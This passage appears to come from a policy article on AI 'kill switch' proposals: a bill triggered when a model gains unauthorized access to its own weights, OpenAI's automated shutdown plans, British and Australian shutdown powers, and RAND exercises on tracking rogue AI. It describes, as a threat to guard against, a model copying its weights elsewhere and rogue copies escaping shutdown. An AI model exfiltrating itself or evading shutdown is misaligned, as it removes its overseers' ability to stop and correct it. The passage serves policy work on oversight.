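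Such an order could be useful early on, because one trigger is a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, the files needed to run a copy elsewhere. Once copies were running on other people's machines, the developer could no longer stop them, even if ordered to. The bill would also exempt models that cost less than about $100 million in computing power to develop, which are presumably easier to run on modest hardware.

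Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government very likely could not use the bill to stop an intrusion immediately. He also worries that companies would do only the legal minimum. A company can act faster on its own if it automates the decision. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but these too would stop only agents that depend on systems OpenAI controls.

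ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a British proposal that would go further. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wants ministers to have emergency powers to shut down data centres as well as AI systems. These powers could cover a copy of a rogue AI in a British data centre whose operator refused to act, but not a copy abroad. In Australia, the independent MP Andrew Gee introduced a private member's bill on 7 September that would require shutdown mechanisms in certain advanced systems. According to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check*, the bill had no date for further debate.

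Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Players in the RAND exercises similarly wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither written one nor built the means to carry it out. They also thought a response to a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China, which a domestic emergency order can't provide.
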